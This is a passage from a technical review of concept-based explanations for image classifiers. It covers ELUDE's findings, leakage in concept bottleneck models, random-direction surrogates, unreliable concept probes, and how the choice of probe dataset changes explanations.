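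The comparison between concepts and classes is more useful, because both have the same assumed frequency. Ramaswamy and colleagues took ten random scenes and the five most important concepts for each according to Interpretable Basis Decomposition. Of these 50 concepts, 36 were harder to learn than the scene they helped to explain. For bathrooms, which scored 43.3%, all five were harder:

| Concept | Score |
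|---|---|
| toilet | 39.9% |
| shower | 18.8% |
| countertop | 12.6% |
| bathtub | 11.1% |
| screen door | 9.6% |

A concept that is easy to learn isn't necessarily good for explaining a model. "Binder" was the only concept easier to learn than "art gallery". It scored 42.6%, while "painting" scored 10.5% and "sculpture" 0.7%.

They conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it has two weaknesses. First, the scene network learned each class from thousands of photographs and could adjust all its layers to do so, whereas some concepts had little more than ten examples and were learned by a single linear layer on top of fixed features. Part of the gap between classes and concepts must come from this difference in training.

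Second, a network can recognise a class more reliably than any of the concepts it relies on. Suppose it has three independent clues to whether a room is a bathroom, each right 70% of the time. The majority verdict will be right 78.4% of the time. A network could therefore use weak evidence of a toilet, a shower and a bathtub to recognise bathrooms more reliably than it recognises any of those objects.

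Poor learnability matters for fidelity because the labels in concept explanations come from people. If the network barely detects screen doors, labelling one as present adds a fact that had little influence on the prediction. The label may still improve agreement with the network, since screen doors tend to occur in certain rooms, but the improvement then reflects what those rooms contain rather than how the network made its prediction.

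### How many concepts people can use

People must also be able to apply an explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph and watched the scores of four possible scenes change with each tick. A comparison group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

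| Explanation | Participants | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Network's choice predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 25 | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the concepts that participants ticked gave the highest score to the network's choice. Perfect ticking would have given 100%, because the researchers used only photographs on which the explanation and the network agree. Mistakes in recognising concepts were therefore enough to lower the figure by about 35 percentage points. In ordinary use, a reader would also see photographs on which the explanation disagrees with the network, and even perfect ticking would then lead to the wrong class. The 16-group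 explanation in *ELUDE* disagrees with the network on more than half of the photographs.

The standard deviations in both percentage columns are large, at 22 to 30 points. If they describe differences between participants, the 4.8-point lead of eight concepts over example photographs has a standard error of about 7.7 points, which is too large to show whether concepts helped at all. The 14.9-point fall in recognition from 8 to 32 concepts is more convincing, with a standard error of about 6.6 points.

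Ramaswamy and colleagues describe 32 concepts as an upper bound on what is useful, which goes further than their results support. Prediction accuracy was only 1.2 points lower with 32 concepts than with 8, and no group tried the task with 64. The limit rests mainly on the preferences mentioned earlier. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33% of participants), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%), and only 6% chose 64. However, the researchers had to halve the number of photographs for the 32-concept group because the full set was too long and overwhelming, which is some evidence for a limit.

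The setting was also narrow. Participants chose among four scenes instead of 365, all the photographs came from two scene groups, and most of them knew little about machine learning. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list of concepts for higher agreement.

Larger studies with people are expensive. *ConSim* (2025) replaces the participants with language models, allowing far more comparisons, though it presents these simulations as an approximation to human studies, not a substitute. Some of its explanations draw on 500 concepts, but to keep the prompts manageable, it shows the language models only those whose importance reaches a threshold.

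### Larger vocabularies

A defender of concept explanations could reply that a missing label is a fault of the dataset rather than the approach. ADE20k's annotators could not label everything, and some of the features ELUDE leaves unnamed are things that already have names. If the dataset is at fault, a larger set of labelled concepts should explain the rest of the model's behaviour.

Zhou and colleagues doubt that the gap would close completely. Even a very large dictionary of concepts might leave some of a network's behaviour unexplained, because the network may use visual features that match no natural human concept. The limits on how much readers can take in are less of an obstacle than they seem, because the explanation of any one photograph can stay short even when the vocabulary is huge.

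Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, take this idea furthest. They work with CLIP, a vision-language model that places pictures and phrases in the same space, and classifies a picture by finding the nearest class name. For each picture, they retrieve the 2,048 closest phrases from a large collection and use a sparse regression to rebuild the picture's position from a few of them. The class name nearest to the rebuilt position is the prediction. These are their results on ImageNet:

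| Source of phrases | Number of phrases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, from class names | 4,000 | 59.18% |
| Flickr30K captions | 45,000 | 61.52% |
| CC3M captions | 186,000 | 62.38% |
| All caption collections | 5.12 million | 62.70% |
| CLIP without concepts | – | 61.88% |

Most of the gain comes early. Increasing the number of phrases about 27-fold, from 186,000 to 5.12 million, adds only 0.32 points. These figures measure accuracy on the true labels, not agreement with CLIP. The concept model is 62.70% accurate and CLIP is 61.88% accurate, so they could agree on anywhere from 24.6% to 99.2% of the pictures. The concept model has to disagree with CLIP on some pictures to beat it, which counts slightly against it as an explanation of CLIP.

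A vocabulary this large also contains phrases that are almost as specific as the classes. For a picture of a West Highland white terrier, the concepts include "white wheaten dog" and, with a negative weight, "maltese dog terrier". Someone who doesn't know the breeds would learn little from these concepts.

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, do measure agreement with the original network. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), starts by asking a language model for 25 short phrases per class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. CLIP then estimates how well each phrase fits each part of a photograph. LAD holds these estimates fixed and finds a direction in the network's feature space for every phrase, so that

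features ≈ Σ (CLIP's estimate for a phrase) × (direction for that phrase)

To explain a new photograph, LAD keeps the directions but no longer uses CLIP. It calculates the positive strengths for those directions that best rebuild the network's features, then passes the rebuilt features through the original output layer. Agreement with the network is 1.000 for both a ResNet34 on 500 ImageNet classes and a ResNet50 on 364 of the Places365 scenes.

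This agreement is not evidence about the names, even though it looks like a complete reversal of ELUDE's result. Agreement was still 1.000 when Akash and colleagues let the method learn its own strengths instead of taking them from CLIP, which left the factors without names. It was also 1.000 with only ten phrases per class. The task is much easier than ELUDE's, because LAD fits a separate set of directions to each class. The output layer will probably still classify features rebuilt from patterns found in cats as a cat, whatever the patterns are called. This result illustrates well why Kumar and Ahuja reject measures based on rebuilt features.

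Akash and colleagues use a deletion test instead, scored so that higher is better. LAD gets 0.902 on ImageNet, against 0.507 for the version without CLIP's estimates. Adding the estimates clearly changes which directions the method finds, and the new ones matter more to the prediction. But FACE, whose factors have no names, scores 0.939 on the same test, so a high score doesn't establish that the "pointy ears" direction responds to pointy ears. A more direct check would be to give the cat class the phrases for an electric guitar and repeat the test.

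Other recent methods draw on a wider range of concepts but don't establish how often their explanations agree with the network's predictions. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, learn a concept space from language descriptions and train it to preserve the structure of CLIP's representation. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maps an ordinary classifier's features into CLIP's space and picks the closest of several descriptions written by language and vision-language models. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) judges a description by how strongly the prediction changes when the features move slightly in the direction it describes. This test shows whether a description matters, but not whether a set of descriptions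 is enough to recover the network's choice.

A direct test of the defender's reply would stay closer to ELUDE's method. Researchers could use a vision-language model to label which ADE20k photographs contain bowling lanes, castles and golf courses, and check a sample by hand, since Schmalwasser and colleagues show that consistent labelling errors distort the concepts. They could then repeat ELUDE's first step with and without the new labels, using one shared list of concepts for all 16 groups, a weaker penalty and equal numbers of photographs per group. If agreement on indoor sports rose well above 0% only with the new labels, the concepts missing from the original vocabulary caused the failure, but if it rose just as much with the original 112 concepts, the cause was the penalty and the unequal group sizes.

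## High scores from concepts without meaning

A concept layer made one bird classifier hardly any easier to explain in terms of concepts, although a network whose output layer receives only concept scores should be the easiest kind to explain this way. Ramaswamy and colleagues applied ELUDE to Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck model, which scores 112 attributes and then chooses among 200 species. A regression on people's attribute labels agreed with the model on only 29.4% of the photographs, compared with 26.6% for an ordinary ResNet18 that names the same birds without a concept layer. Agreement was measured on about 1,160 photographs, so chance alone could produce this 2.8-point gap.

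The weights don't match well either. For each species, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the ten most important attributes in the regression with the ten most important in the classifier's own output layer. The two lists shared two attributes on average, compared with 0.9 for two lists of ten drawn at random from the 112 attributes. The regression's lists also include some odd attributes. Buff-coloured eyes, for example, are in the top ten for 69 of the 200 species.

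A linear layer refitted on the classifier's own attribute scores reached 89.3%, far above the regression's 29.4%, although both use 112 inputs with the same names. Adding just eight unnamed mixtures of the scores to the labels also brings agreement above 80%, while the ordinary network needs 32 unnamed features to reach that level.

Part of this gap probably comes from the labels. Koh and colleagues trained the classifier on majority labels, which would nearly identify the species by themselves. A regression on those labels could hardly score as low as 29.4%, so this one probably used the noisier labels for individual photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues instead suspect that the gap comes from the classifier's scores. They point out that the classifier became much less accurate when Koh and colleagues converted its continuous scores into yes-or-no answers, which suggests that the exact values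 contain information the attribute names don't.

### Leakage through continuous scores

Leakage is information about the output that passes through a concept score without being part of the named concept. Suppose a classifier gives "black wings" a score of 0.98 for crows and 0.94 for ravens. A person would read both as "yes". But an output layer that computes 100 × score − 96 gets 2 for the crow and −2 for the raven, so it can separate the two species even though both have black wings. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, because the team helps it predict "male".

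Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that ordinary training doesn't prevent a concept's score from carrying other information, because it rewards the score for predicting the concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In the worst case, one score could encode the entire picture, with the first digit giving the concept and the later digits everything else.

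An experiment on Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes that each contain one object, demonstrates leakage. The model had to predict the object's shape, and its only concepts were the object's colour and size, which barely help. It predicted both concepts perfectly and got every shape right. Two other models, which had to turn their concepts into yes-or-no answers before predicting the shape, were right only 29.7% of the time. The first model's concept scores also contained information that was useless for the task. Knowing them removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, beyond what the true concepts reveal.

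A surrogate given these scores could copy the model perfectly, but someone who knew only the object's colour and size would have almost no idea which shape the model would predict.

Researchers often measure leakage one concept at a time, using a score from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025):

leakage of concept *i* = max(0, [I(score *i*; class) − I(label *i*; class)] / H(class))

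H(class) is the uncertainty about the class, and I is how much knowing the score or label reduces it. If the true "black wings" label removes 4% of the uncertainty about the species and the model's score removes 9%, the leakage is 0.05. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average leakage of 0.052 for a basic bottleneck model and 0.108 for a probabilistic version.

A low leakage value doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. One model in the same comparison has a leakage of only 0.002, but it bypasses its concepts and predicts the class from the image. The formula also misses information that appears only when several scores are combined. In synthetic tests of a related measure, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of the estimate depended on the type of classifier used to make it.

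### Random directions

Leakage can occur without a trained concept layer. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that enough randomly drawn directions can reproduce a network's output exactly.

Their proof assumes that the network's features lie in a flat subspace of *m* dimensions. This means that each list of features *a* is a mixture of *m* fixed patterns, so *a* = *U z*, where the columns of *U* are the patterns and *z* gives the amount of each. Now draw *K* random directions and write them as the rows of a table *P*. The "concept scores" are

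*c* = *P a* = (*P U*) *z*

If *K* is at least *m*, this gives at least as many equations as unknowns, and random directions are almost certain to make the equations independent. We can therefore solve for *z*, rebuild the features and apply the original output weights *W*:

logits = *W U* (*P U*)⁺ *c*

The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which undoes the multiplication by *P U*. Everything in front of *c* combines into a single table of weights, so the result is a weighted sum of concept scores, the form that is supposed to make an explanation readable.

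The two-feature network from the first example shows how this works. Its bedroom weights were 1.5 and −0.5, and its kitchen weights were 0.5 and 1. Suppose the random directions are (2, 1) and (1, 1), and someone names them "feathers" and "snow":

feathers = 2*a*₁ + *a*₂

snow = *a*₁ + *a*₂

Solving these gives *a*₁ = feathers − snow and *a*₂ = 2 × snow − feathers. Substituting them into the network's own formulas gives

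bedroom = 2 × feathers − 2.5 × snow

kitchen = −0.5 × feathers + 1.5 × snow

A photograph with features 2 and 1 has a feathers score of 5 and a snow score of 3. These scores give a bedroom logit of 2.5 and a kitchen logit of 2, the same as in the network, and the logits match for every other photograph too. The explanation that bedrooms have feathers and lack snow therefore has perfect fidelity on every measure.

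One direction would not be enough, because photographs with features (2, 1) and (1, 3) both have a feathers score of 5, but the network outputs "bedroom" for the first and "kitchen" for the second. Two directions would still be enough if the network had a third feature that always equalled the sum of the other two, because the features would still lie in a plane.

Real features probably lie on or near a curved surface. For this case, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a theorem on random projections. Under this theorem, the number of directions needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension, but only logarithmically with the number of features. Recovering the output may then require a surrogate more flexible than a weighted sum.

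This matters for any explanation that computes its concept scores from the network's features, but it doesn't help a random explanation whose inputs are people's yes-or-no labels. If a post-hoc bottleneck computed 660 continuous concept scores from ResNet18's 512 features, those scores could determine all the features, so the bottleneck could copy the network exactly even if someone shuffled the concept names.

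To test the argument, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained linear layers to classify CIFAR-100 images from their scores along random directions in the feature space of CLIP's ResNet-50. As they added directions, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck, and the error in reconstructing the features fell. Bottlenecks trained with named concepts from Broden, ConceptNet (a database of everyday knowledge) and GPT-3.5 did only marginally better than the same number of random directions. The results were similar on CUB, CIFAR-10 and a synthetic dataset called Elements.

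These results measure accuracy, not agreement with the original classifier. Kumar and Ahuja's check on random explanations partly makes up for this, since a flexible mapping reached 97.6% agreement there. The experiment also doesn't prove that the named concepts were wrong. Correct concept directions would preserve the features just as well as random ones and get a similar score, so high accuracy doesn't show whether the concepts are correct.

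### Accurate probes that detect something else

Researchers can respond by checking each concept separately. Many methods, including TCAV, find a concept's direction by training a linear classifier, known as a probe, on the network's features. If the probe classifies new images accurately, researchers usually conclude that it has found the concept.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show why this conclusion is unsafe. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the features of a ResNet50, using 50 Broden images with the object and 50 without. On average, the probes classified 81% of new images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

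They then trained a second set of probes without any examples of the object. For "horse", they collected 50 images without horses that the first probe had mistaken for horse pictures, and trained a new probe to separate these from other images without horses. Across the 148 objects, these new probes detected the real object with 74% accuracy. Their directions were close to the original ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0). For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44.

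Annotators sometimes fail to label objects, so a few of the 50 images without a horse label may have contained a horse. A good probe would be especially likely to pick those images, which would make the second set of probes look better than it should.

Another of their experiments doesn't have this problem. They replaced the background of each test image with a random one, and the accuracy of the standard probes fell from 83% to 55%, barely better than guessing. Some of this drop may have occurred because the pasted backgrounds looked unnatural and confused the network, rather than because the probes relied on the original backgrounds. But the probes' weights also suggest reliance on the background, since on average only 16% of the evidence in favour of a concept came from the part of the image that contained it. The "car" probe, for instance, also responded to roads and vegetation.

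A surrogate can benefit when a concept probe mistakenly responds to more than its named concept. A "car" score that also reflects roads and vegetation is more useful for predicting a scene classifier's output than knowing only that a car is present. Fidelity may therefore fall when researchers correct the probe.

Probes that do better on random backgrounds can be less accurate on unaltered images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained some probes to match the outlines of objects and ignore their position in the image. These probes reached 61% accuracy on random backgrounds, compared with 57% for standard probes that also ignored position. On unaltered images, they reached 73%, compared with 85% for the standard probes.

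### The price of yes-or-no concepts

The most direct remedy for leakage is to round every concept to yes or no before it reaches the output layer. Crows and ravens then both get a 1 for black wings, and the difference between 0.98 and 0.94 disappears. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) compared three models that do this with three that use continuous concepts. The yes-or-no models had almost no leakage on any dataset, but their accuracy varied widely.

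| Dataset | Yes-or-no concepts | Continuous concepts | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

Rounding does not lower performance on CUB. Koh and colleagues saw a large drop because their classifier had learned to use continuous scores before they rounded them, while these models worked with yes-or-no concepts from the start. This suggests that leakage in the bird classifier was avoidable.

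PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes. Even a classifier given the true concept labels got only about 12% of the pictures right, so most of the continuous models' accuracy must come from leakage. These models still predicted the concepts with 98–99% accuracy, so concept accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

These numbers also limit how often a concept explanation could agree with the model. Suppose 12% is close to the best accuracy the labels allow. A surrogate that uses only those labels and a model that is 75% accurate can then both be right on at most 12% of the pictures. Even if the surrogate also copied the model's mistakes on the 25% it gets wrong, the two would agree on at most 37%.

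Almudévar and colleagues propose a gentler remedy, a training penalty that pulls each score towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent. At its strongest setting, the penalty removed all measured leakage from the Shapes3D model, but accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1%. On CUB, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. They argue that such losses aren't a fault, since the model was relying on information it wasn't supposed to have.

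How well the penalty works depends on its strength and the dataset. On CIFAR-10, even the strongest setting reduced leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6% of the uncertainty about attributes outside the concept list. Alshami and colleagues' version of the method still scored 72% on PartImageNet, far more than the concepts can support, so a lot of information must have leaked. On CUB, their version predicted only 72% of the concepts correctly, compared with about 96% in Almudévar and colleagues' own experiments.

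Rounding each concept's score to yes or no doesn't guarantee that the concept means what its name suggests, either. Nine yes-or-no answers are in principle enough to tell 365 scenes apart, and twenty random directions rounded this way can produce more than a million patterns. A long list of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could therefore predict a network's output quite well.

### The case for tolerating leakage

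Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be inaccurate and few people will use it. He proposes keeping the leaked information but training the model so that it still responds properly when a person corrects a concept. He adds a term to the training objective that measures the model's error after every concept is set to its true value.

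His main example is a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed features. It was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the 22 concepts, and the two models predicted the concepts about equally well. For each species, he also compared the two models' five most heavily weighted inputs. They shared 4.31 on average, close to the 4.45 shared by two restricted models trained from different random starts. Without the extra training term, the average was only 2.01.

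This is good evidence that a model can leak and still use its named concepts sensibly, but much weaker evidence that those concepts explain its output. The five largest weights may all belong to named concepts while the 500 unnamed features, each with a small weight, together determine many of the predictions. The unnamed features must matter a great deal, because the restricted model's accuracy is 25.7 points lower.

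Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either, and that a partial explanation is still useful. That seems right, as long as the reader knows how much the explanation leaves out. His classifier at least keeps the unnamed features separate, as ELUDE does, so a researcher could measure how much they contribute. When the same information is inside a score called "black wings", a reader can't tell it is there.

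### Limits, baselines and direct tests

Limiting the number of concepts makes it harder to rebuild the features from the concept scores. With fewer random directions than the subspace has dimensions, exact recovery is generally impossible. But nobody knows that dimension in advance for a real network, and a limit does little about scores learned during training, since each can contain information beyond its own concept. A limit also greatly reduces accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga's restricted model, with 22 bird concepts and little leakage, reached 47.6%.

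Researchers can add a random baseline without lowering the explanation's fidelity. They replace the named directions with the same number of random ones, fit the surrogate in the same way and report both results. If named concepts reach 90% agreement and random ones reach 86%, only the four-point difference could be evidence for the names. The test is most informative for short lists of concepts, because random directions also reach high agreement once there are enough of them.

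A related check shuffles the concept labels among the training photographs and retrains the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the picture or its class, so if the model still classifies well, class information must be leaking through the concept scores. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses this check and finds strong leakage in a model that takes continuous concept scores from a vision-language model, but none in its own model.

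The most demanding option is to test whether the concepts are right. In Elements, an object's shape, colour and texture determine its class, so Schmalwasser and colleagues could write down the correct rule for assigning objects to the 36 classes from their concepts. They applied this fixed rule to the concept scores and compared the result with that of a trained output layer.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained output layer | Fixed rule |
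|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained layer scores almost perfectly in every row, so its scores give no sign that the concepts are faulty. Random label errors do little harm because they tend to cancel out, unlike a vision model's consistent mistakes.

Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text descriptions, has the second-highest concept accuracy in the table, but its result with the fixed rule is close to the 3% that guessing would get. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that it often failed to detect concepts that were present. Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a detector can be right most of the time by marking every concept absent. Papers should therefore report concept accuracy separately for pictures with and without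 the concept.

Even this may not be enough when concepts always occur together. Alshami and colleagues tested bird models on synthetic pictures in which one of a species' attributes was replaced by another. The models detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, although most had a concept accuracy of 95–96% on ordinary photographs. They had apparently learned which attributes belong to each species, so they could predict a yellow belly without using the part of the picture that shows it.

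Direct tests like these require either true concept labels for the images the network is meant to handle or specially made pictures, and few datasets have either.

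## How the choice of probe dataset changes the explanation

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained a 365-class scene network with three methods: regression on concept labels, NetDissect's neuron labels and TCAV's concept vectors. They applied each method once with ADE20k and once with Pascal. The network and the methods stayed the same, so any difference between the two sets of explanations must come from the photographs, their labels or chance.

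### Regression on concept labels

For ten randomly chosen scenes, Ramaswamy and colleagues listed the concepts with the largest weights in each regression. These are six of the ten:

| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Ice hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
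| Conference room | swivel chair, table, microphone, chair, document | bench, napkin, plate, candle, table |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

For eight of the ten scenes, the two lists share exactly one concept, and for the hockey arena and the legislative chamber they share none. A little of this mismatch is only a difference in wording, since one hardware store list has "shelf" and the other has "shelves".

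The Pascal explanation of the hockey arena has just two concepts, and neither has much to do with ice hockey. The network probably predicts this scene for very few Pascal photographs, which would leave the regression almost nothing to learn from.

Chance may account for more of the differences than the table suggests, because Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report how much the lists would change between two random halves of ADE20k. The same paper's 37-concept bedroom sum was probably also fitted to ADE20k, but it doesn't include cup, tapestry or lamp, three of the top five concepts here. Choices other than the dataset therefore also change the explanation, possibly the penalty or the concept list.

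### Neuron labels

NetDissect labelled 123 neurons with both datasets. In the main text of the published version, Ramaswamy and colleagues say that 60 of these neurons (49%) got very different labels. The appendix lists 69 (56%), and their conference slides also give 56%, so 69 is probably correct. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

For 35 of the 69 neurons, at least one of the two labels was weak, with an overlap score below 5% when NetDissect requires 4%. A slightly different sample of photographs could have changed those labels. Other cases are harder to explain this way. For example, neuron 257 matched "bus" with a score of 27.9% on Pascal, but its best label on ADE20k was "tent", at 4.2%.

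The scoring method itself can make a neuron's explanation change between datasets. NetDissect scores a concept by how closely its regions overlap the top 0.5% of the neuron's activations, however common the concept is. Suppose a neuron detects buses perfectly. If buses cover 0.5% of the total picture area, the two regions can match exactly, for a score of 100%. If buses cover only 0.02%, most of the top 0.5% must lie elsewhere, and the score can't exceed 0.02 / 0.5 = 4%. Tents could then score higher and become the explanation, even if they match the neuron only weakly.

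Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether the relabelled neurons respond to both concepts, in which case both labels would be partly right. Only 7 of the 69 neurons were highly activated by both, so they concluded that this doesn't explain why the labels differ. Their check is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the two datasets using the same names for concepts. Eighteen of the 69 neurons have the Pascal label "bus", "train" or "airplane". All 18 score zero for that label on ADE20k, probably only because the name doesn't occur in that dataset, where the annotators wrote "autobus", "railroad train" and "plane".

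### Concept vectors

For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted vectors for 32 concepts that appear in more than 1% of the photographs in the two datasets combined. The vectors predict their concepts well, ranking photographs correctly 92.0% of the time on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal.

Yet the two vectors for the same concept are nearly at right angles. The 32 published cosine similarities have a mean of 0.087, as the table reports. The main text gives the average as 0.078, which equals the median, so it apparently reports the median instead. "Ceiling" has the most similar pair (0.267). The two "sofa" vectors have a similarity of −0.009, although they rank photographs correctly 95.9% and 91.2% of the time.

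These similarities are low, but a little higher than unrelated vectors would give. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 1/√512 = 0.044 of zero, so an average of 0.087 over 32 pairs is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is also unclear how high the similarity could have been. A vector fitted to limited data contains noise, so even vectors fitted to two halves of the same dataset won't match exactly. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) measures this for mathematical concepts in language models and finds a split-half reliability of about 0.70 in the middle layers, which limits the cosine that any single concept can show. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report split-half reliability. It could be low for their vectors, because a concept that appears in 1% of ADE20k has only about 120 training examples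 for a vector of 512 numbers.

Comparing vectors for different concepts would give another useful baseline. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) makes this comparison in models that take both images and text as input. The vectors fitted to two sets of images that both test an object's orientation have a similarity of at most 0.20, which is low but in most cases higher than the similarity between vectors for different concepts. According to the paper, a similarity of 1 should not be expected, because each set of images is only a proxy for the concept.

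### Base rates, co-occurrence and framing

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the datasets contain different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's photographs (roughly 730 in the training set) but only 0.5% of ADE20k's (roughly 60). A penalised regression can easily keep "dog" as a concept when fitted to Pascal but will often drop it when fitted to ADE20k. This may be why the Pascal explanation uses "dog" as evidence about corn fields.

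Base rates can't explain every difference between the two datasets' explanations, though. Ramaswamy and colleagues also mention chairs, which appear in 16.7% of ADE20k's photographs and 13.5% of Pascal's. That difference is too small to explain why "chair" is a top concept for legislative chambers with ADE20k but not with Pascal.

Explanations also differ because some concepts appear together in one dataset but not in the other. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated pictures that strongly activate their Broden concept vectors, and found water in the pictures for "boat" and grass or hay in those for "horse". A dataset with boats in dry dock and horses in city streets would presumably give different vectors. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls this problem entanglement, and introduces the synthetic Elements dataset so that researchers can build probe datasets to study it.

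In a regression, a change in how often two concepts occur together can change both of their weights. Suppose a network's bedroom score depends on how much bedding is visible, which nobody has labelled. In two datasets, the score has a correlation of 0.6 with "bed" and 0.4 with "lamp". The datasets differ only in *r*, the correlation between beds and lamps. If we scale the score and both concepts to have the same spread, ordinary regression gives

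weight of bed = (0.6 − 0.4*r*) / (1 − *r*²)

weight of lamp = (0.4 − 0.6*r*) / (1 − *r*²)

| | Beds and lamps unrelated (*r* = 0) | Beds and lamps usually together (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of bed | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Weight of lamp | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| Variance explained | 52% | 38% |

The network is the same in both columns, but a lamp counts as evidence for a bedroom in one and against it in the other. Neither result is an error. In the second dataset, lamps usually appear with beds, so the coefficient for "bed" already includes most of a lamp's positive effect.

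The explanation also depends on how the photographs are framed, because the regression can only give weight to concepts that appear in them. ADE20k's photographs of whole bedrooms produce an explanation with a lamp, a blind and a tapestry, while Pascal's close-ups of beds produce one with bedclothes, wood and a frame.

### Whether an explanation holds only for its probe dataset

Ramaswamy and colleagues show that explanations fitted to two probe datasets look different. They conclude that these explanations can only be used for images from the same distribution as the probe dataset, but their results don't establish this, because they don't show that an explanation fitted to one dataset predicts the network badly on the other.

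Different weights can give identical predictions. Suppose beds and pillows always appear together in a dataset. Then 4 × bed, 4 × pillow and 2 × bed + 2 × pillow give every photograph the same score, so all three have the same fidelity on this dataset. The penalty is also the same, because the weights add up to 4 in each case. Which one the regression returns depends on details of the software. Their scores differ only on photographs that contain a bed or a pillow but not both.

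In the bed and lamp example, by contrast, the change in weights matters. When applied to the second dataset, the weights from the first explain only 14% of the variance, compared with 38% for weights fitted to the second. We couldn't tell from the weights alone whether a change in them matters.

The same goes for concept vectors. The vectors (1, 10) and (1, −10) point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.98. But if the two features are uncorrelated and the first has 100 times the standard deviation of the second, the first feature dominates both scores, and the scores have a correlation of +0.98. Cosine similarity treats all directions in feature space equally, while predictions depend mostly on the directions in which the data vary. Real cases are probably less extreme, because the penalty in Ramaswamy and colleagues' regressions discourages large weights on features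 that hardly vary.

There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues could separate the training images perfectly for all 148 of their concepts, so many different directions fitted the labels equally well. When they fitted a "dog" vector in several ways, the TCAV scores across 1,000 classes were strongly correlated, although some methods tended to pick up different features. All of those vectors came from the same images, so the comparison doesn't test a change of dataset.

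Schmalwasser and colleagues come closer to the test we need. They fitted a set of concept vectors for one small network on each of four kinds of images from Elements, then applied each set to pictures of single objects. The table compares these sets with reference vectors fitted to the full set of single-object pictures. The last column gives the accuracy of the fixed rule that classifies objects by their concepts.

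| Images used to fit the vectors | Cosine similarity to reference | Concept accuracy on single objects | Accuracy with the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects | 0.96 | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.97 | 70% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.57 | 89% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns | 0.47 | 77% | 21% |

The last row supports Ramaswamy and colleagues' warning. Vectors fitted to abstract patterns were 98% accurate on new patterns of the same kind, but much less accurate on single objects and nearly useless with the fixed rule. Similarity predicts these failures poorly. The vectors with the highest similarity had the lowest concept accuracy, probably because they pointed in the right direction but their cut-off between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place.

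A vector can be accurate even when its similarity to the reference is close to zero. In Schmalwasser and colleagues' comparison of label sources, vectors trained with random label errors were 98% accurate and had a similarity of 0.02, while those trained on CLIP's labels were 56% accurate and had a similarity of 0.05. The average similarity of 0.087 between ADE20k and Pascal could therefore occur whether the vectors transfer very well or hardly at all.

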